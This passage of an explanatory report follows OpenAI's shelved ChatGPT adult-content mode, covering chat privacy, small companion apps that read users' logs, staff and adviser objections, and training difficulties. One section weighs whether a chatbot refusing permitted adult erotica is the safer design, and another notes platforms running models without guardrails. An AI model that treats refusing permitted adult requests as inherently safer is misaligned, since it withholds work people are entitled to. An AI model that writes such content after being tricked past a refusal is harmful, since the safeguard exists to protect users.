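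Carpenter's main concern was privacy. Commenting on the October 2025 WIRED article, she wrote that she had no problem with people expressing their sexuality creatively, but worried about making it normal to share intimate data with big AI businesses. In March 2026 she warned in WIRED that people should be aware of "a surveillance aspect to the data", as quoted by Rescripted.

People easily forget that the company that owns a chatbot keeps a written record of their chats, because talking to a machine feels anonymous. Prindle Institute (2026) compares chatbots to a maid whose employers talk freely in front of her because they don't regard her as a peer, though the maid keeps no such record.

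If OpenAI had released Naughty chats, any sexual fantasy an adult typed into ChatGPT would have gone to the company's servers. Becher reports that OpenAI's privacy policy covers collecting and storing all conversations, including explicit ones, though users can limit some of this in their settings. The age check might also have linked the account to a verified adult, so a false name would have offered less protection.

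Users could have chosen a temporary chat, which does not appear in the history. But OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to Rescripted. A temporary chat therefore mainly hides the conversation from a partner or colleague who opens the app.

If a user had shared a sexual fantasy in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT's memory could have brought it up again later. That would help a user who wanted to continue the story, but it could embarrass them if a detail affected a reply while they were sharing their screen at work. Users can turn off the "reference chat history" setting, but that does not delete the original conversation.

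OpenAI may also use conversations to train new models unless the user opts out. Carpenter's essay *The Afterlife of a Prompt* describes how private expressions become material for the system and lose their emotional context. A trained model doesn't store its users' messages as separate records, and it is unlikely to repeat any particular one, but models sometimes memorise unusual passages. A company can't easily remove one person's contribution after training, so opting out after a year of sexual chats may be too late to affect the models OpenAI has already trained.

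Employees could also have read the message in some cases. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it sends conversations to human reviewers when its systems detect that a user is planning to harm others, and that the reviewers may contact the police about an imminent threat. A story about two adults in bed should not trigger a review, but software might mistake a violent fantasy for a plan. OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private from advertisers doesn't restrict its own reviewers.

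Courts can also override a user's choices. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The obligation lasted until late September. The newspaper was looking for evidence about its articles, but the order also applied to intimate conversations. Carpenter points out that American medical privacy law does not protect what people tell an AI "therapist", and conversations with a chatbot lover are even further from its scope.

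Finally, the message could have leaked. In October 2025, Malwarebytes reported that two AI companion apps had exposed millions of private chat logs, some of them sexual, through a misconfigured database. OpenAI has far more money and staff for security than these companies, but in March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

### What small developers can read

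Privacy on the smallest services can be much worse. Seewa AI told users that "What happens between you and your companion stays between you" and that it encrypted all conversations. But Campo admitted to the Bureau that he could read every message and see every photo users uploaded. The site had tagged about a third of the photos as "intimate". "It's scary how much people trust websites," he said, adding that he needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible.

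The other developers had similar access to users' chats. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter in London, had read many users' chat logs and found them "quite disturbing". Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a roleplay app from Romania with his wife, said they review flagged content themselves. Reading flagged messages is a normal safety practice, and OpenAI's reviewers do it too. But Campo was also reading conversations to understand his users' psychology, and his site's privacy promise was false. The Bureau interviewed only four developers, whose practices may not be typical, but it also reviewed dozens of platforms and reports that visible chat logs and weak age checks are common.

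### Whether refusal protects people

People who cannot get erotica from ChatGPT may look for it on such sites. The Bureau found this after Character.AI stopped teenagers from talking to its chatbots. Reddit filled with young users asking for alternatives, and small developers went there to recruit them. "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," Colley said. Luong got his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a few TikTok influencers. His platform let people connect models that had no safety guardrails and would "pretty much say anything". The Bureau also found a popular chatbot on one of these platforms that was looking for a "perfect suicide partner".

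Some people clearly do move, but it is unclear what share, because the developers only meet those who arrive. Their accounts would not include a teenager who lost access to Character.AI and took up something else. When ChatGPT refuses to write a sex scene for adults, their position is also different, because they haven't necessarily lost a companion they were attached to.

Refusing to offer erotica can reduce total harm even if some people go to a worse site instead, depending on how many do. If a small site does three times as much harm per user as ChatGPT's erotica would have done, refusing reduces total harm as long as fewer than a third of the people who would have used the feature go to such a site. If the site is ten times as harmful, the limit is a tenth. Many people would probably have tried Naughty chats only because it was already in an app they used, and they are unlikely to search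 Reddit for a substitute. People determined to have sexual chats would search, and they may include those most at risk of becoming dependent.

This calculation leaves out the feature's value to adults who would have enjoyed it without harm, and the differences between weaker services. Some alternatives are safer, such as an open model that an adult with a good computer can run at home, where no company receives the conversation. Cristina López G, a former analyst of harmful chatbots, told the Bureau that users already teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards. "You don't eliminate demand," she said. These home-made chatbots may protect privacy very well, but nobody is there to notice a user in crisis.

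Devlin has discussed a similar problem with Britain's plan to ban under-16s from social media. She cited child-protection charities' fear that a ban could push vulnerable young people into "darker places", and preferred to change the platforms' design, for example by ending infinite scroll. The charities' fear is about children, so it doesn't apply directly to adults who want erotica, but her remedy applies more easily. OpenAI could have allowed explicit text while keeping it out of memory, training and advertising. A rule requiring the same of every companion service would also protect the people who had already gone elsewhere.

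Many people use ChatGPT for help with their work, health and money, so adding their sexual fantasies would have put an unusually complete record of their lives in one account. A separate app would have avoided this problem, however well ChatGPT was run. Someone else is more likely to read chats on a small erotic chatbot, but if the user gave an invented name, that reader may not learn who wrote them.

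## Why OpenAI delayed and then shelved the feature

OpenAI postponed adult mode within two weeks of the discovery of the "Naughty chats" setting and put it on hold later in March 2026. The company gave a short public explanation each time. Most other details come from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, and several of the objections they described predate the leak.

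### Opposition before the leak

On 14 October 2025, the day Altman promised erotica, OpenAI announced a group of outside advisers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that their role is to "advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy interactions with AI. According to The Decoder, Altman posted his promise hours later without telling employees beforehand, which caused frustration inside the company.

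OpenAI briefed the eight-member council on adult mode in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal's sources said all eight opposed it. The members argued that AI-written erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways past the age check. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

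Coverage of the meeting may have made it sound slightly more formal and colourful than it was. The Decoder wrote that the council "voted unanimously", but also that members "pushed back", so it isn't clear that anyone held a vote. Its headline attributed the "suicide coach" phrase to the advisers in general, though only one of them used it. A vote would not have bound OpenAI, which had already told the council that it planned to go ahead. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) quotes the Journal's description of the members as "unanimous—and furious".

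Engadget wrote that the advisers' concerns "appear to have been well-founded", citing the age system's 12 per cent error rate. That rate supports their warning about minors but is irrelevant to their warning about emotional dependence, which was an expert judgement made with very little research on erotic chatbots available.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January OpenAI also dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, whose team wrote the rules for using the company's products. The Journal reported the dismissal in February. According to its sources, Beiermeister had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. She also thought OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation material were too weak and that the company could not reliably keep teenagers away from adult content.

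OpenAI said it had dismissed Beiermeister for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that OpenAI spoke well of her work and denied that her departure was related to concerns she had raised at the company.

Both sides agree that Beiermeister lost her job but disagree about why. Newser's headline is accurate, but readers will naturally take it to mean that she lost her job because of her opposition. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, went further, calling the affair "shady" and telling readers to "read between the lines". His main clue was that Beiermeister had started a mentorship programme for women while the American government was pressing companies to end diversity schemes. If that were the reason, however,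 her dismissal would have had little to do with erotica.

Beiermeister objected to adult mode and was then dismissed. That sequence is consistent with retaliation, but a genuine complaint from a colleague could also explain the dismissal. Retaliation would be less likely if the colleague complained before Beiermeister began objecting.

Newser mentioned the resistance from staff and advisers in an article dated 11 February, so the dispute was public 15 days before Android Authority published the strings.

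### The delay in early March

Alex Heath of the publication Sources first reported the delay, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, "but getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

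That last remark doesn't fit well with the first. If OpenAI had merely moved its engineers to other work, it would have had no need to add that the feature wasn't right yet. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's later report, internal concerns and technical challenges also contributed to the delay. Android Authority was probably wrong to conclude on 9 March that the team "doesn't appear to be running into roadblocks" and was just shifting priorities, though this was a fair reading of the remark about priorities.

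Tom's Guide and The Decoder both called this first delay indefinite, and nearly every outlet then used the same word for the hold at the end of the month. OpenAI gave no date in either case. But in early March it still intended to launch adult mode, and by the end of the month it had not decided whether to launch it.

### What OpenAI said about the hold

The Financial Times reported the hold on Thursday 26 March, according to Akash Sriram of Reuters. The Next Web dates that report to Wednesday and the closure of Sora, OpenAI's video app, to Monday of that week. Other outlets date the closure to Tuesday, so The Next Web is probably a day early on both.

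An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times that the erotic model was "on hold", as Business Today (2026) reported. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" on the subject, and the company also wanted to focus on its main productivity tools. When the news agency AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Reuters had received no reply by publication, and Axios got none either.

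Many headlines used stronger verbs than OpenAI had. Engadget and Newser wrote that the company "drops" the plan, and Engadget's first sentence described it as "indefinitely" abandoned, which is close to a contradiction. The Decoder reports that people inside OpenAI had discussed scrapping the project entirely, but the company has not publicly said that it did.

Waiting for research is sensible, since nobody had run a trial of erotic chat, but OpenAI named no study, researchers, deadline or result that would lead it to launch. A company that wanted to cancel the feature without admitting it could have given the same explanation. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Altman's statement in October that OpenAI could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Either the company thought then that it had enough evidence about erotica and later changed its mind, or it made the promise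 without checking whether it did.

### What staff objected to

According to the Journal's sources, employees worried not only about the age check but also that people would use erotic chats compulsively, that the chats would replace real relationships, and that the content would become increasingly extreme. The last worry had received little attention elsewhere. A user who grows bored with one kind of scene may ask for a stronger one, and a chatbot trained to please will usually comply. This escalation is plausible, but any evidence the employees had for it is not public.

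The Financial Times reported a more general objection that an erotic chatbot did not obviously fit OpenAI's stated mission of making sure AI benefits humanity. Supporters could have replied that pleasure and sexual self-knowledge are benefits too. One senior employee left over the issue and told the newspaper that AI should not replace friends or family and that "you should have human connections". Engadget refers to this person as "he", so he is apparently not Beiermeister. His account is the most direct evidence of staff opposition because he was describing his own reasons for leaving, not his colleagues' views.

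### What worried investors

Investors complained that OpenAI was risking its reputation for a small gain, according to the Financial Times. They had already seen xAI get into trouble over Grok's sexualised images. The argument is unlikely to have surprised OpenAI, which had listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec.

OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web, which reported that the company listed them among the top risks to its business in a document for investors that same week. Launching a feature that its own advisers expected to deepen users' attachment could have made such a suit harder to defend. Android Authority quoted a suit in which the family of a user named Austin alleges that ChatGPT turned from a tool into "a friend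 and confidante" and finally into a "suicide coach", a phrase very close to the one the adviser had used in January.

In *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Axios saw signs that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Gus Hurwitz, who studies technology and competition at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, told Axios that this was no time to "spook potential investors" with legal, regulatory or political uncertainty.

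### Why the model was hard to train

Two people familiar with the project told the Financial Times that OpenAI had difficulty training models that had previously avoided erotic content. AI companies usually teach a model to refuse by training it on many requests for forbidden material paired with refusals, and by rewarding it when it refuses. The model learns a general tendency to refuse, which also affects requests unlike any in its training, so an engineer can't remove it for adult users by deleting a list of banned words. To change that tendency, OpenAI would have had to train the model again on erotica it was willing to allow and on requests the model should still refuse.

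This retraining apparently caused a new problem. The Next Web reports that when engineers used datasets with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. Newser describes the difficulty as removing illegal material from the datasets. Both accounts could be right, because a model picks up themes from its training text, and large collections of sexual writing are likely to include many taboo subjects.

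Filtering by topic is difficult. A filter that blocked every mention of incest would also block a summary of *Oedipus Rex* and a survivor's account of abuse. A filter that considers context makes mistakes, and ChatGPT has so many users that even rare mistakes add up. Suppose, for illustration, that adults asked for a million explicit scenes a day, that one in a thousand included forbidden material, and that the filter caught 99 per cent of those. Ten would still reach users every day, and one screenshot is enough for a news story.

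The Next Web concluded that the feature was "resistant to being built safely". That may be true of fully explicit fiction at the standard OpenAI wanted, but it is less clearly true of the setting in the strings, which described only "spicier, adult-themed language". A mode limited to swearing and bolder innuendo would probably have avoided much of this difficulty. OpenAI didn't release that either, which suggests that technical problems weren't the only obstacle or that the company never planned such a mild version.

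### The retreat from "side quests"

OpenAI closed Sora on Tuesday 24 March, two days before news of the hold. Disney's plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters for Sora's videos also collapsed. OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout, a way of buying products inside ChatGPT, too. Executives called such projects "side quests", a video-game term for optional tasks. TechSpot reports that OpenAI was turning towards business customers and building a "superapp" that would combine ChatGPT, its web browser and its coding tool. Newser quotes TechCrunch, which described the industry's direction as "less about porn and memes and more about business and war".

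The retreat explains Sora's closure better than it explains the hold on adult mode. Sora used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue, whereas erotica in ChatGPT would have been text, which takes far less computing power to generate. Adult mode instead took up engineers' and safety staff's time and did some harm to the company's reputation. A change of priorities alone also wouldn't require research into emotional attachment. OpenAI cited both the change of priorities and the need for this research, and both were probably real reasons.

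### Which objections changed the decision

The advisers' opposition can't have been enough by itself to make OpenAI shelve the feature, because OpenAI heard it in January and was still promising a launch in early March. Something must have changed in the next few weeks, or become harder to ignore.

The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection "may have been the decisive" one. The timing gives this some support, since the hold came in the same week as Sora's closure and the warning to investors about lawsuits. But no outlet has reported when the investors first complained, and the engineers may have spent those same weeks finding out how bad the filtering problem was. The objections also reinforced each other, because adult mode was expected to make too little money to justify overriding its many opponents.

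### Whether press criticism mattered

Analysts disagreed about the influence of public opinion. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Axios that public pressure over child safety and mental health had been increasing since OpenAI announced its plans. Hurwitz would view the hold first as "simply a pure business decision". These views can be combined, because public anger contributes to the political uncertainty Hurwitz thought investors would dislike.

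OpenAI also faced some pressure to allow erotica. In October, Ji had told Fortune that the announcement looked like OpenAI's way of showing users who were demanding erotica that it had heard them.

There is no evidence that Android Authority's headline, or the word "pornification", affected the decision. The delay came less than two weeks after the article, but the plan had already missed its December date, and the advisers had objected in January. OpenAI's stated reason in late March, emotional attachment, resembles the companionship frame in some of the coverage, but the advisers had raised the same concern before the leak.

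The Journal and the Financial Times are more likely to have had some effect, because they published what insiders were saying. An adviser's private warning has few consequences for a company, but once a national newspaper prints the phrase "sexy suicide coach", investors and lawyers suing the company read it. People who talk to reporters about an internal dispute often hope for that result. However, OpenAI had announced the first delay before the Journal published its detailed account of the council meeting, so that report could have influenced only the later hold.

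Better evidence would be internal messages or investor papers from February and March that cite particular articles, or an account from someone who took part in the decision. The date of the decision would also help, because the Journal's March report could not have caused the hold if OpenAI had already settled on it. The lawsuits may eventually make some of this evidence public, since courts can order a company to hand over relevant documents.

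### Android Authority's two headlines

Android Authority used metaphors of movement in both its February headline, about a "first step", and its 26 March headline, about OpenAI "retreating". The second was much better supported because it rested on a Financial Times report and OpenAI's confirmation. "Retreating" was also more accurate than "drops", which other outlets used, because it left open whether OpenAI would try again.

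The outlet's tone towards its readers had changed too. In February it joked about what people would do with the feature, but in March it told those who had been waiting for adult mode, "you're not going to like this news". Its main concern had also shifted from pornography to dependence. The March article attributed the hold to unhealthy attachment and the risk to minors, and it included a reader poll on whether people felt dependent on chatbots, which had collected 1,588 votes.

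Android Authority's March report on the hold does not mention Naughty chats, and none of OpenAI's quoted statements uses the label. Android Authority's 9 March article had described the find as evidence of a feature for "this upcoming 'adult mode'", stating as fact what had been an inference in February. The setting very likely went on hold along with adult mode, but this is an inference.

### The rules and the app in late 2026

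On 20 August 2026, Graham Barlow reported in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* that ChatGPT had begun to swear. During a chat about the animated series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, it used the f-word to stress how awful a character was. Barlow had used milder language such as "God damn", but had not asked for strong language. His colleagues had noticed the same change, and he quickly found two Reddit threads about it.

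The swearing Barlow got from ChatGPT is poor evidence that OpenAI had revived its plan. Under Naughty chats, an adult would have switched on a setting and then asked for spicier language, but Barlow got the swearing unprompted, and it wasn't sexual. A new model or an adjustment to ChatGPT's default personality could easily have caused it. The episode suggests that OpenAI's models could become coarser without any adults-only setting.

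OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in effect since 20 November 2026, ban sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, anything that sexualises people under 18, and exposing minors to age-inappropriate sexual material. They contain no rule for or against erotica about consenting adults. The *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer protections for children and teenagers among the changes, but nothing about sexual content for adults.

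The missing rule doesn't amount to permission. The usage policies govern what people may do with OpenAI's products, while the Model Spec governs how the models should respond, so ChatGPT can refuse a request that breaks no usage policy. The policies also forbid "circumventing our safeguards". An adult who asks for an explicit scene has probably broken no rule, but may break one by tricking ChatGPT into writing it after a refusal.

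The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec allowed erotica only in a few contexts, but OpenAI has since revised the document, including on 24 March and 29 October 2026, so the 2025 wording may not reflect the current rule. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was filtering graphic erotic content out of ChatGPT for all users.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no setting for adult content among the changes from late September to the end of October 2026. Two of the new features are limited to people aged 18 and over, but neither involves sex. One suggests the user's next message in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The other is the "dot", an agent that keeps working on a task between conversations and can text updates to some American subscribers. In March OpenAI had said it was delaying adult mode partly to make ChatGPT "more proactive". The dot is much more like an office assistant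 than a chatbot lover, although some users may well become attached to theirs.

On 20 October OpenAI also introduced locked chats, which hide chosen conversations from the ordinary history behind a PIN. People might find this useful for erotic chats or for other things they want to keep private, such as plans for a surprise party. Locking a chat does not change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether it may use the chat for training.

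Release notes record what a company chooses to announce, so they can't rule out unfinished work. The change note for the version with the Naughty chats strings didn't mention the setting either.
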